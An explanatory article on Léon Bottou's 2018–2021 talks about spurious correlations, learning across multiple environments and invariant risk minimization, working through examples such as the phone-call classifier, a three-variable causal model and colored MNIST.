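# Léon Bottou's talks on causal invariance and out-of-distribution generalization

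## The talks and their starting point: the statistical problem is only a proxy

The machine learning researcher Léon Bottou gave several versions of his invited talk *Learning Representations Using Causal Invariance* between 2019 and 2021. In it, he discusses why learning systems often predict well on data that resemble their training data but badly on other data. He argues that these systems rely on correlations peculiar to how the training data were collected. He proposes comparing data from several sources and learning what stays the same across them.

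Bottou, born in France in 1965, began working on neural networks in the late 1980s and is best known for his work on stochastic gradient algorithms, the step-by-step methods used to train most of them. He gave the talks while at Facebook AI Research. According to his *Biography*, he worked there from March 2015 to February 2026 and is now a visiting scholar at the Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's in-house research centre in New York.

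### Training, testing and spurious correlations

An engineer who wants a program to recognize cats in photographs does not usually write rules for cats. The engineer collects examples, each with an input x (the photograph) and a label y (the right answer), and a learning algorithm adjusts a function f until f(x) agrees with y as often as possible. The ordinary form of this procedure is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given n examples and a family of candidate functions, ERM picks the function with the smallest average error,

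(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label.

A low average error on old examples is of little use unless the error on new ones is also low. To expect this, the engineer assumes that all examples, in training and in use, are drawn independently from one unchanging probability distribution. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. If the assumption holds and there are enough examples for the richness of the family of functions, the average error on the sample comes close to the expected error over the whole distribution. Researchers check this by holding back part of the collection as a test set.

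A statistical guarantee covers only the distribution the data came from. Bottou (2015) explained this limitation in terms of software contracts in *Two big challenges in machine learning*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Lille. A sorting routine fulfils its contract on any list. An imaginary product called "DeepVisotron", which detects 1,000 object categories with less than 1% errors, has a much weaker contract, because the 1% refers to a particular test set and is no longer guaranteed when the images change. A programmer can therefore rely on the sorting routine in a new application, whereas the recognizer may produce nonsense there.

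Out-of-distribution generalization means predicting well on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Spurious correlations are a large part of the difficulty. The slides for the 2020 Brussels version of Bottou's talk *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance* define them as correlations "that we do not expect to hold in future use cases". Such a correlation can be real in the training data rather than a fluke of a small sample, in which case a larger sample from the same source will confirm it. Because the definition depends on the intended use, a correlation that misleads in one application may be sound in another.

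### From one dataset to several

Bottou gave the earliest talk in the series, *Artificial Intelligence Unsupervised Learning and Causation*, as an evening colloquium at LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, on 6 March 2018 (the date comes from that afternoon's programme, LIP6's *Masterclass avec Léon Bottou*, 2018). The talk had another title and plan than the later ones, but he was already arguing that statistics and meaning are different things, and that average test scores hide the difference. A language system gets most of its score from frequent sentences such as "How do you do?" and very little from a sentence about four masked men who turn up as a bank is closing. Grammar, he suggested, may exist to help people build sentences for new situations, an ability that an average over existing sentences hardly measures.

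Bottou thought that knowledge of causes might supply what was missing, and he looked for that knowledge in the shape of a single dataset. A plot of average temperature against altitude for many places may contain a hint that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. For example, if y is a smooth function of x plus noise unrelated to x, the cloud of points has the same vertical thickness all along the curve, but its horizontal thickness generally varies.

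With David Lopez-Paz and three other colleagues, Bottou had trained a neural network to detect hints of this kind. No large collection of scatterplots with known causal directions existed, so they made one. They drew x from a random mixture of bell curves, passed it through a random smooth curve and added random noise to obtain y. They labeled the resulting plot 1 and the same plot with its axes swapped 0, and repeated the process 100,000 times to build a training set. On a standard collection of 100 real cause-and-effect pairs, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the network reached 79%, the best result at the time.

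They then applied the network to photographs. For each of twenty object categories, they separated features that help to cause the object's presence from "anticausal" features, which appear because the object is there. In all twenty categories, the top anticausal features lay inside the box drawn around the object more often than the top causal features did. Bottou put the probability of this happening by chance at 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. That figure generously assumes the categories are independent, even though the same pre-trained network was used for all of them. But the effect vanished when the team replaced the network with a correlation coefficient, so the network was responding to something beyond correlation. The larger aim was to train models of the world with a distance measure sensitive to causal hints, but Bottou told the audience that he did not know how to construct one.

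On 7 December 2018, Bottou and five colleagues held a workshop on causal learning in Montréal at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In the workshop announcement, *Causal Learning*, Arjovsky, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2018) listed six obstacles between machine learning and artificial intelligence. The first was that learning algorithms solve a statistical problem as a proxy for the task of interest, and that spurious correlations are often easier to learn than the task itself. The second was that a system trained on one large i.i.d. dataset tends to fail with full confidence when conditions change. To address this, they proposed searching for rules that hold across multiple environments, where each environment is one source or condition of data collection. They were wary of the older programme of reconstructing full causal graphs from data, whose methods they considered hard to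 scale and dependent on untestable assumptions.

Bottou first presented the new approach in full in May 2019, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in New Orleans. *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance* (2019), the abstract of that keynote, describes joint work with Martin Arjovsky, Ishaan Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, with whom he developed the method called invariant risk minimization. The main change from the Paris talk is that the approach starts from several datasets that exemplify the same concept but have different biases. A researcher with only one dataset must rely on the fine shape of the cloud of data points and on assumptions about noise to separate cause from coincidence, but one with several can compare the clouds and see which relationships differ between datasets.

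Bottou repeated the talk at New York University on 7 October 2019, which NYU Tandon covered in *Facebook AI researcher kicks off modern AI seminar series* (2019), and ten days later at the Institute for Advanced Study's *Workshop on Theory of Deep Learning* (2019) in Princeton. He gave it in Brussels in late January 2020 at EGC's *20e Conférence francophone sur l'extraction et la gestion des connaissances* (2020), a French-language conference on data mining, and again on 1 June 2021 in the Simons Foundation's *Seminar and Problem Sessions on Mathematics of Deep Learning*. The abstract stayed the same from New Orleans to Brussels, but Bottou rewrote it for the Simons audience in *Mathematics of Deep Learning Seminar*, adding that he would also discuss "some of the current problems with this approach".

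### What makes a drawing a mouse?

Bottou's argument begins with the reason for using machine learning at all. In Lille he had introduced it with a result from *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book on the learning machines of the 1960s. Minsky and Papert proved that a broad class of these machines cannot tell whether a drawn shape is one connected piece, although a simple conventional algorithm can. Connectedness has an exact mathematical definition, so a programmer can write a procedure to check for it and prove the procedure correct.

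People can tell a drawing of a mouse from a drawing of a piece of cheese at a glance, but nobody can state formally what makes an image represent a mouse. Without that specification, nobody can prove a program correct. Bottou sees two ways forward. Engineers can write rough rules for recognizing mice and program those, or they can collect labelled pictures, formulate a statistical problem about them, and give that problem to a learning algorithm. More data and computing power make the learning approach more effective, but they make the rule-based approach harder because the rules have to cover more cases.

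The second route substitutes a statistical problem for the real task of saying whether a picture shows a mouse. The statistical problem is to find a function with low expected error under the distribution that the collected pictures came from. Bottou calls this problem a proxy for the real task. The two can differ because a concept does not depend on how often its instances appear in particular surroundings. In 2015, Bottou showed photographs of cars from ImageNet, the large collection of labelled images behind much of the progress in computer vision, and asked whether a car is any less of a car when the context is wrong.

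His main example is a classifier, presented by Maxime Oquab and colleagues in 2014, that detects what people in photographs are doing. It takes an image with a box around a person and outputs labels for the person's action. Its accuracy of about 70% was the best at the time. Bottou's slide shows the label "giving a phone call", followed by four question marks, beside a picture where it is plainly doubtful. He first defends the algorithm. In a typical dataset of still images, a person near a phone is probably making a call, because people take and keep pictures of phone calls but seldom of someone standing beside an idle phone. He then says that an algorithm that exploits this selection bias is "statistically correct and is also missing the point".

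Both halves of that verdict can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 pictures in the collection show a person close to a phone, and 900 of those show a call. A classifier that outputs "giving a phone call" whenever it finds a person close to a phone is right 900 times, and a test set from the same collection will confirm the 90%. If the classifier is then used on camera footage from an office where phones sit on desks all day, and only 50 of every 1,000 frames with a person close to a phone show a call, the same rule is right 5% of the time. Ten million more pictures from the original source would not have helped, because they would only have made the 90% estimate more precise.

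Bottou uses the phone call as an illustration and does not count how many of the system's errors came from this shortcut. The classifier had other weaknesses too, since about 30% of its answers on the benchmark were wrong. The example does show that when the test pictures share the bias of the training pictures, an engineer cannot tell from a good test score whether a system has learned the action or its usual surroundings.

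### Datasets too large to curate

The statistical problem can still be a good proxy if someone chooses the data carefully. In Bottou's account, engineers in the 1990s curated training sets by hand to cover all the cases of interest, and the resulting systems went into service. His example is the check-reading machines that AT&T, Lucent and NCR built around convolutional neural networks. Datasets were small enough to curate this way; an early character-recognition network of 1989 had 9,000 training examples, a number described as "whopping" in the slides. By the 2010s datasets had become too big to curate, and learning algorithms, in Bottou's words, "recklessly take advantage of spurious correlations".

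He had made the same complaint in Lille, where he rated ways to improve an application, giving one plus sign to a better algorithm, three to better features and six to better data. Bottou argued that big data exists because machines collect it automatically, so nobody checks that its distribution matches the conditions of use, and that all large datasets are therefore biased. His premise shows only that nobody has ruled out bias, not that every large dataset has it. His history is also a practitioner's recollection that uses one deployed system to represent a decade. Still, it explains reasonably well why the i.i.d. assumption became riskier as datasets grew: nobody was still doing the work that had made it roughly true.

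Careless selection is only one source of bias. Bottou also lists confounding, where a hidden factor influences both the input and the label, and feedback loops, where a system's own decisions shape its next training set. The Lille keynote contains a small model of such a loop. A website shows two items, one above the other, and the chance of a click is the position's effect multiplied by the item's appeal. The true position effects are 0.8 for the top place and 0.2 for the second in one context, and 0.6 and 0.4 in another. The site's model uses a single pair of values for both contexts, say the midpoints, 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose an item with appeal 0.10 starts on top in the first context, above a better item with appeal 0.12. The top item is clicked at a rate of 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, so its estimated appeal is 0.08 / 0.7, or about 0.114. The better item is clicked at a rate of 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024,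 so its estimated appeal is 0.024 / 0.3 = 0.08. The worse item therefore stays on top, and the next round of data will support the same mistake.

To show that such biases had already distorted research, Bottou cites two results from outside his group of collaborators on invariance. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros asked whether a field intent on beating the latest benchmark had "perhaps lost sight of the original purpose". In 2016, Allan Jabri, Armand Joulin and Laurens van der Maaten studied visual question answering, in which a system answers a question about a picture. They concluded that the systems of the day did not perform significantly better than ones designed to exploit dataset biases. Bottou had given the Paris audience an example in which the question is "What is covering the ground?" and the possible answers are snow, candies, grass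 and refuse. A system that has learned which answers are common can do well on such questions without using the picture.

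## Why shuffling loses information, and what invariance adds

If a spurious correlation is one that will not hold in future use, someone has to know which correlations will fail. Some of that knowledge comes from outside the data. A farmer, for example, knows that green grass does not make an animal a cow. The rest has to come from past observations. Bottou points out that this is puzzling, since people distrust a correlation because it did not always hold in the past, yet it appears in the data they collected in the past.

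Bottou says, "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" Data come from different places, times and experimental settings, each with its own biases, and a spurious correlation is stronger in some environments than in others. Engineers then merge the records, shuffle them and treat them as i.i.d. After that, they can see only the average strength of the correlation.

Bottou illustrates this by comparing photographs with film. Films share the photographs' bias towards people who are making a call, but they also include frames from just before and after the call. Suppose that 90% of the photographs of a person near a phone show a call, and 60% of the film frames do. An equal mix gives 75%, but so would two sources that each had a rate of 75%, so the mix doesn't show whether the rate varies between sources. Keeping the sources separate shows that it does, which is a reason to doubt that either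 rate will hold in an office.

### Keeping track of the source

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives MNIST as a real case. This collection of handwritten digits, a standard test for decades, derives from data released by NIST, the US standards agency. In the original data, 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and 500 high school students wrote the test digits, which were substantially harder to recognize (Yadav and Bottou, 2019, *Cold Case*). The creators of MNIST wanted training and test sets with similar distributions, so they split the students into two groups of 250, put one group's digits in each set, and filled up both sets with digits by Census employees.

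This made MNIST a fair test under the i.i.d. assumption, but it removed a ready-made test of whether a system trained on one group's handwriting could read another's. The groups also differed in how single digits were cut out of the forms, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025).

Yadav and Bottou traced every MNIST digit back to its writer, so the environments can be separated again. They also recommend shuffling MNIST before training, because otherwise about half the images in a typical small training batch come from one writer. This does not contradict Bottou's slogan, because shuffling loses information only if the records lose their source labels.

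In *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (2020), Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel tested the argument on visual question answering. They divided the training questions into environments using prior knowledge, existing annotations or automatic clustering, and trained a network to favor patterns that were equally predictive in every environment. This clearly improved accuracy on a benchmark whose training and test questions have different distributions of answers. Random partitions brought no benefit, which suggests the improvement came from the information in the grouping and not from the training method alone. Treating two existing datasets as separate environments instead of pooling them produced a small gain.

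A poor choice of environments can also cause problems. If someone sorts pictures by label, for example, each environment contains only one label, and no relationship between picture and label can remain stable. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) give the safer rule of splitting a dataset by a variable that the target does not influence, such as one whose value was set earlier.

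Bottou takes his formal setting from the same work. Each environment e has its own distribution Pₑ over inputs and labels. The learner receives examples from a few environments and has to find a predictor that works in many others.

### Why preparing for the worst case is not enough

Robust learning already makes use of separate environments. Write Rₑ(f) for the expected error of predictor f in environment e. Robust learning looks for the f that minimizes

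maxₑ [Rₑ(f) − rₑ],

where the baseline rₑ is a constant that makes allowance for environments with more noise. This looks quite different from pooling the data, but Bottou shows that the two are closely related.

Call the largest of these quantities M. The task is then to make M as small as possible while keeping Rₑ(f) − rₑ ≤ M in every environment. Under standard mathematical conditions, the solution comes with a set of weights λₑ, all zero or positive and summing to one, for which

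Σₑ λₑ ∇Rₑ(f) = 0.

∇Rₑ(f) is the slope of the error as the parameters of f change. The equation means that f is a stationary point of the weighted error, so no small change to f improves it at first order. A weighted sum of the environments' errors is the error on a mixture of their distributions, so robust learning amounts to ordinary training on a mixture with well-chosen proportions.

The guarantee has the same scope. With the baselines at zero, the error on any mixture of the training environments is a weighted average of their errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The mixtures form the convex hull of the training distributions, which for three distributions is a triangle with one at each corner. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) state in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that preparing for the worst mixture is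 therefore the same as preparing for the worst training environment. In the phone example, every mixture of photographs and film frames has a rate of calls between 60% and 90%, so an office where the rate is 5% lies outside the hull.

Bottou's example is a system that classifies search engine queries. Some queries become more popular from day to day, some less, and some stay level. The table adds invented figures to this example. The first two days are the training environments, and the classifier's error rate on each type of query stays fixed.

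| Type of query | Day one | Day two | Day three | Classifier's error on this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising ("ECE seminar") | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Steady ("orange juice") | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Falling ("back to school") | 40% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| **Error over all queries** | 11% | 14.5% | 18% | |

No mixture of the first two days contains more than 20% rising queries, so none has an error above 14.5%. Day three has 30% rising queries and an error of 18%. Its distribution is twice day two's minus day one's. For the rising queries, this gives 2 × 20 − 10 = 30, and the same formula gives the other two rows. The weights, 2 and −1, sum to one, but because one is negative, day three is not a mixture of the first two days. Robust learning therefore doesn't cover it, even though it is only one more day of an ordinary trend.

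### How invariance allows negative weights

Suppose now that a predictor f is stationary in each training environment separately, so that ∇Rₑ(f) = 0 for every e. Then

Σₑ λₑ ∇Rₑ(f) = 0

for any weights at all, because every term in the sum is zero. This is the central step of Bottou's argument. In robust learning the slopes only have to cancel out at one particular set of weights. If they are +1 on day one and −1 on day two, they cancel in an equal mixture, but with weights of −1 and 2 they add up to −3, and the predictor is no longer stationary on day three. If both slopes are zero, it remains stationary on day three and on any later day that continues the trend.

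But the new distribution must be a weighted combination of the training distributions. Two environments define only one line of such combinations, and part of that line is meaningless because it requires negative probabilities. In the table, the trend reaches 0% "back to school" queries on day five and would have to reach −10% on day six. No combination can give positive probability to an input that has zero probability in every training environment. The argument therefore does not cover the office camera's pictures if the camera records from an angle that never occurs in the photographs or films.

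A stationary predictor is also not always optimal. It is optimal if the error is convex over the family of functions, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, but neural networks generally lack this property. Combining the errors from different environments with negative weights can also turn a bowl upside down. If the errors in two environments are 3(w − 1)² and (w − 1)², then twice the second minus the first is −(w − 1)², and the shared best value w = 1 becomes the worst. With squared error and a linear predictor, this happens only when the combination is not a genuine probability distribution. Even an optimal predictor can have a large error if the new environment is hard.

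*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) also uses negative weights, but extends robust learning to them directly. The more negative the weights it allows, the harder the method pushes the errors in the training environments to be equal. If they all equal c, every combination with weights summing to one also has error c. This controls the size of the error, which stationarity does not. But when some environments are noisier than others, the method may have to predict worse than it could in the less noisy ones.

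Rosenfeld and colleagues asked how much harder the problem becomes once negative weights are possible. They analysed a repeated game in which a learner chooses a predictor and an adversary then chooses a combination of environments, and they measured the learner's regret, its total error minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. Limited negative weights made the problem exponentially harder to compute but did not require much more data. In both versions of the game, ERM or a variant with added noise achieved the best possible worst-case rate of regret. The possibility of extrapolation alone is therefore no reason to abandon ERM, and Bottou's argument also needs the assumption that some useful relationship stays the same across environments.

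### A cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate that assumption with a system of three variables:

- X₁ is random, with mean zero and variance σ².
- Y equals X₁ plus independent noise of variance σ².
- X₂ equals Y plus independent noise of variance 1.

X₁ is thus a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

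For a rule that predicts aX₁ + bX₂, the expected squared error is

(1 − a − b)²σ² + (1 − b)²σ² + b².

Pooling equal amounts of data replaces σ² by its average, 15. The first term vanishes when a = 1 − b, and the rest is smallest at b = 15/16, so ERM gives the cause a weight of only 1/16 and the effect 15/16. These weights suit the training data, where X₂ follows Y much more closely than X₁ does. Robust learning does not help, because whatever its baselines, it gives X₂ a weight between 10/11, the best value for the first environment, and 20/21, the best value for the second.

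When the learner can use both variables, the best weights differ between the two environments, so no single rule is optimal in both. But if the learner ignores X₂, the best weight on X₁ is exactly 1 in both. The rule Y = X₁ is invariant in this restricted sense, but its training error is much larger.

| Environment | Error of the pooled rule | Error of Y = X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| σ² = 10 (training) | 0.92 | 10 |
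| σ² = 20 (training) | 0.96 | 20 |
| σ² = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| σ² = 10, X₂ held at 0 | 18.8 | 10 |
| σ² = 10, X₂ held at 1,000 | about 879,000 | 10 |

The last two rows change how X₂ arises while leaving Y alone. If X₂ can take any value, every rule that gives it some weight has an unbounded error. If X₁ can take any value too, so does every rule that gives X₁ a weight other than 1, and only Y = X₁ keeps the error bounded.

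As long as the link from Y to X₂ stays the same, the pooled rule has a smaller error than the invariant rule whenever σ² is above about 0.88. Arjovsky and colleagues are therefore too generous to the invariant rule when they write that it works well for all σ, while robust learning works well here for σ between 10 and 20. Someone who is sure that the link will never change should use X₂. The invariant rule protects against a change in the link, but its training error is ten to twenty times that of the pooled rule. It would also fail the equal-error test of risk extrapolation, since its errors in the two training environments are 10 and 20.

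### Invariance as a mark of causation

The invariant rule in this example is also the causal one, and Bottou thinks the connection is general. An intervention is a deliberate change to part of a system, such as holding X₂ at 1,000. To predict its outcome, one needs to know what it changes and what it leaves the same. The philosophers James Woodward and Nancy Cartwright, whom Bottou cites, have studied this link between causation and invariance closely. Bottou sees the same link in Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for reasoning about diagrams of cause and effect, because one can use it to work out which conditional probabilities an intervention leaves unchanged.

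Peters and colleagues had turned the idea into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction. They assume that the environments differ through interventions on variables other than the target Y. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes is then the same everywhere. In the linear version, the procedure works as follows:

1. Take every possible subset of the input variables.
2. For each subset, test whether a regression of Y on those variables has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in every environment.
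3. Keep the subsets that pass, and report only the variables that belong to all of them.

The true set of causes passes with high probability, typically 95%. When it does, the variables common to all passing subsets all belong to it, so the procedure rarely selects a false cause. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, one gene's activity varied more after other genes were knocked out than in ordinary observations, so the empty subset failed. Once the researchers accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, and the second gene passed as a possible cause.

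This procedure makes the shuffling argument precise. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so even the empty subset passes and the procedure identifies no causes. Adding an environment can enlarge the set of causes that are identifiable in principle, but never shrink it. Pooling environments shrinks this set but makes each test more powerful because the samples are larger, and Peters and colleagues describe this as a trade-off.

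But invariance across a few environments does not prove causation. Suppose that in the three-variable example the noise in Y has variance 10 in both environments, and only the variance of X₁ changes. The best rule using both variables then has weights 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂ in each environment, so it is invariant even though it relies almost entirely on X₂, an effect of Y. Invariant causal prediction still gives the right answer, because {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} both pass its invariance test and it keeps only the variable they share, X₁. A method that selects the most accurate invariant rule would keep X₂, and would fail if someone intervened on it.

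Despite this gap, Bottou prefers to look for invariance directly instead of first reconstructing the full graph of causes and effects. Finding which variables are connected is hard, he argues, and finding the direction of each arrow is harder. Some systems have no natural graph. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It does not specify which is the cause, yet it holds across a wide range of experiments and is useful for prediction.

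Invariant causal prediction avoids building the whole graph, but it still needs a list of meaningful variables. It also tests every subset of them, over a million for 20 variables. And it requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment, so in the original example, where the noise variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, it would reject even the correct subset, X₁ alone. Photographs present a more basic difficulty, because one pixel does not cause another. As Arjovsky and colleagues argue, the causes and effects are among the things in front of the camera, and a learning system has to construct variables for them from the pixels before it can look for invariant relationships.

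## How an invariant representation is learned, and the colored-digit test

As the three-variable example showed, an invariant predictor may not exist when the learner can use all of the raw input. Bottou therefore changes the family of functions from which the learner chooses. A statistician who knows that a variable is misleading leaves it out of the model, and Bottou wants the learner to discover what to leave out. He divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a final layer w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Φ keeps X₁ and drops X₂, an invariant predictor does exist, namely the rule Y = X₁. When Φ is linear, the dropped information is its nullspace, the set of input changes that leave the features the same. Bottou calls this "the censored information".

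### From a constraint to a penalty

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, expresses this idea as a constrained problem. Writing w∘Φ for the predictor that applies Φ and then w, the learner must

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the condition that, in every training environment e, no other final layer on top of Φ has a smaller error than w.

For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the condition means that examples with the same features must have the same average label in every environment where those features occur. A representation that gives every input the same value satisfies this condition whenever the average label is the same in every environment, but it is useless for prediction. The sum of errors is meant to exclude such solutions.

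The problem is hard because each constraint contains its own optimization problem. To check a single Φ, a program has to find the best final layer for every environment, then repeat the search after each change to Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty that measures how far the final layer w is from optimal, which training can reduce in small steps.

An obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and each environment's best final layer, fails even in the three-variable example. Suppose the representation passes on X₁ and c times X₂, and the final layer has weights 1 and 0. The right answer is c = 0. In the environment with σ² = 10, the best weights on the original variables are 1/11 and 10/11. At c = 0.01, the best final layer therefore needs a weight of about 91 on the scaled X₂, and the squared distance is over 8,000. The penalty keeps growing as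 c approaches 0, then drops to zero at c = 0.

The slope of the error with respect to w behaves better. In this example its square is proportional to c², so it falls smoothly to zero. But it leaves a loophole: halving all the features and doubling w leaves every prediction unchanged while halving the slope. By repeating this, a learner could make the penalty as small as it liked without becoming any more invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing the final layer. The representation becomes the whole predictor f, and all that remains of the final layer is a dummy multiplier θ, fixed at 1. This gives the practical method, IRMv1:

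minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + κ · (dRₑ(θf)/dθ at θ = 1)² ],

where κ is the weight of the penalty.

The multiplier is only a test. If making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and f is penalized. Bottou calls θ a "frozen" domain adaptation layer. Domain adaptation means adjusting a predictor to a new source of data, and IRMv1 favors predictors for which this kind of adjustment, rescaling the outputs, would not reduce the error in any environment.

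The rule that ERM finds in the three-variable example, with weights of 1/16 and 15/16, does not pass because its best multiplier is about 0.985 in the first environment and 1.008 in the second, rather than 1 in both. Its slopes at θ = 1 are about +0.59 and −0.59, which cancel in the pooled data but not after squaring. The rule Y = X₁ has a slope of zero in both environments, but its errors add up to 30, against about 1.9 for the ERM rule. Its IRMv1 objective is therefore lower only when κ exceeds about 41.

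### The linear case

For a linear predictor with weight vector v, the penalty is zero when

v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 for every e.

In other words, v is orthogonal to the error gradient in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for convex errors, this holds exactly when v can be split into a linear representation and a final layer that is optimal in every environment. The representation must discard every direction in which a gradient points. At Y = X₁, the gradients in the two environments are (0, −20) and (0, −40). Both lie along X₂, so the representation drops X₂.

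This condition is weaker than the one in Bottou's argument about negative weights, which required the gradients themselves to be zero. Here the gradients may be large, as long as they point in directions the representation discards. The predictor is stationary only among predictors built on the same representation, and the extrapolation argument applies only to those predictors.

The zero predictor, v = 0, also satisfies the condition, whatever the gradients are. With squared error, the solutions for each environment form an ellipsoid that passes through zero, and the candidates for an invariant predictor lie where all the ellipsoids meet. In the three-variable example, they meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the error term is lower at (1, 0). With finite samples, the solutions are less exact. Bottou drew 10,000 examples from each of two environments and marked two solutions, with weights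 of about (0.92, 0.03) and (1.19, −0.09), one on each side of the exact answer.

A predictor that is invariant across the training environments may still fail to be invariant elsewhere. Theorem 9 of the IRM paper gives conditions under which it carries over. The label must be a linear function of some causal variables plus noise that is independent of them and has mean zero. The inputs may be a linear scramble of these variables and others, including effects of the label, provided that some linear map recovers the causal ones. The data need not be Gaussian, and the learner needs no causal graph. With d inputs and a representation of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent features, the theorem requires more than

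d − r + d/r

training environments in "linear general position". Roughly, this means that the environments are different enough for each new one to rule out further false solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, given enough environments, only exceptional coincidences violate this condition. The predictor is then invariant in all environments if and only if it is invariant in the training environments.

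With 100 inputs, the theorem requires more than 52 environments if the representation keeps 50 features, and more than 199 if it keeps only one. For the three-variable example it requires more than three, although two are enough. "Invariant Risk Minimization" calls the result pessimistic. Its simulations with 20 inputs, ten of them causes of the label, used only three environments, yet IRMv1 recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM in all eight variants, usually by orders of magnitude.

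They could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear predictors. They tried to formulate a nonlinear version of general position and show that it almost always holds, but did not succeed. The case for using IRMv1 with neural networks therefore rested on experiments.

### Digits in misleading colors

The experiment that Bottou showed in his talks, colored MNIST, turns the handwritten digits into a problem with two classes. Arjovsky and colleagues constructed each example in three steps:

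1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%.
3. Color the digit red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colors with a probability that depends on the environment.

The swap probability is 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Color therefore agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in testing. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three environments. A learner that pools the training data can predict better from color than from shape, because color is right 85% of the time on average.

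The network is a multilayer perceptron, which consists of fully connected layers. In Bottou's slides, it has 256 hidden units and takes images of 14 × 14 pixels. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) reports that the original work used a larger version with two layers of 390 hidden units. The table shows the results from the slides and from the final version of the paper, with two hypothetical rules for comparison.

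| Predictor | Accuracy with training colors | Accuracy with test colors |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM), slides | 84.3% | 10.1% |
| Pooled training (ERM), paper | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariance penalty, slides and paper | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images, paper | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Color alone (hypothetical) | 85% | 10% |
| Perfect use of shape alone (hypothetical) | 75% | 75% |

The two ERM baselines differ, and another version of the paper gives a third, 86.6% and 14.6%. The slides' figures date from the New Orleans keynote, from which MIT Technology Review reported 84.3% and 10%. They are almost exactly what a rule using color alone would achieve. The paper's 87.4% exceeds 85%, the most that any rule based on shape and color should reach in the training environments, so the network had probably memorized some of the randomly flipped labels. Whichever baseline one uses, the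 invariance penalty raises accuracy on the reversed colors by at least 49 points.

The network's accuracy falls by about four points when the colors are reversed, while that of the grayscale network, which receives no color information, falls by half a point. MIT Technology Review therefore slightly overstated the result when it concluded that the network had learned to disregard color and use shape alone. Arjovsky and colleagues also compared how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output in different environments. These frequencies were closer to each other than under ERM, except at the extremes, where there were few examples.

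*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) explains the result by reducing each image to two values of ±1, one for shape and one for color, with a label that is also ±1. The best prediction from color alone is 0.8 times the color in one training environment and 0.6 times the color in the other, so rescaling any fixed multiple would improve it in at least one environment. The best prediction from shape is 0.5 times the shape in both. With exact knowledge of the two distributions, IRM and its version with a dummy multiplier both select the shape rule, although this does not hold at every noise level. When the colors are reversed, the error of the shape rule stays at 0.375, while that of the pooled rule rises to 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a constant prediction of 0.

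### Choosing the penalty weight

A real network has to find this solution by training, and the outcome depends on the settings. In his slides, Bottou says only that he had the penalty "tuned high", so that it was nearly zero by the end of training. The paper does not explain how the penalty weight for colored MNIST was chosen. *DivIL* (2025) reports a weight of about 91,257, found by a random search over 50 trials. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) gives the original value as one million. Kamath and colleagues describe a random search for IRMv1 that kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments.

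A search of that kind uses data from the test environment, when the experiment is meant to test whether a network can generalize there without having seen it. It also became normal practice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls choosing settings on test-environment data "the standard for CMNIST". The usual alternative, holding back some data from the training environments, works against invariance here, because the color rule scores 85% on them and a perfect shape rule only 75%. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* did use held-back training data, but only to choose among four penalty weights of 10,000 or more. In the linear simulations, Arjovsky and colleagues had set the weight using one of the training environments. The 66.9% result therefore shows that training can produce a mostly invariant network with the right settings, but not that an engineer who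 had never seen the reversed colors would have found those settings.

Optimization is also difficult. Bottou's slides describe the penalty as "very nonconvex", so the result depends on where training starts. Large penalty weights make this worse, because the useless zero predictor also has no penalty. The original recipe begins with 190 steps of more or less ordinary training and then raises the penalty weight abruptly. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the experiment, found that training was unstable across random starts. It also found no principled way to choose a stopping point from the training environments alone. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* later suggested that starting from a network trained with ERM could probably replace such delicate schedules.

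### What the construction assumes

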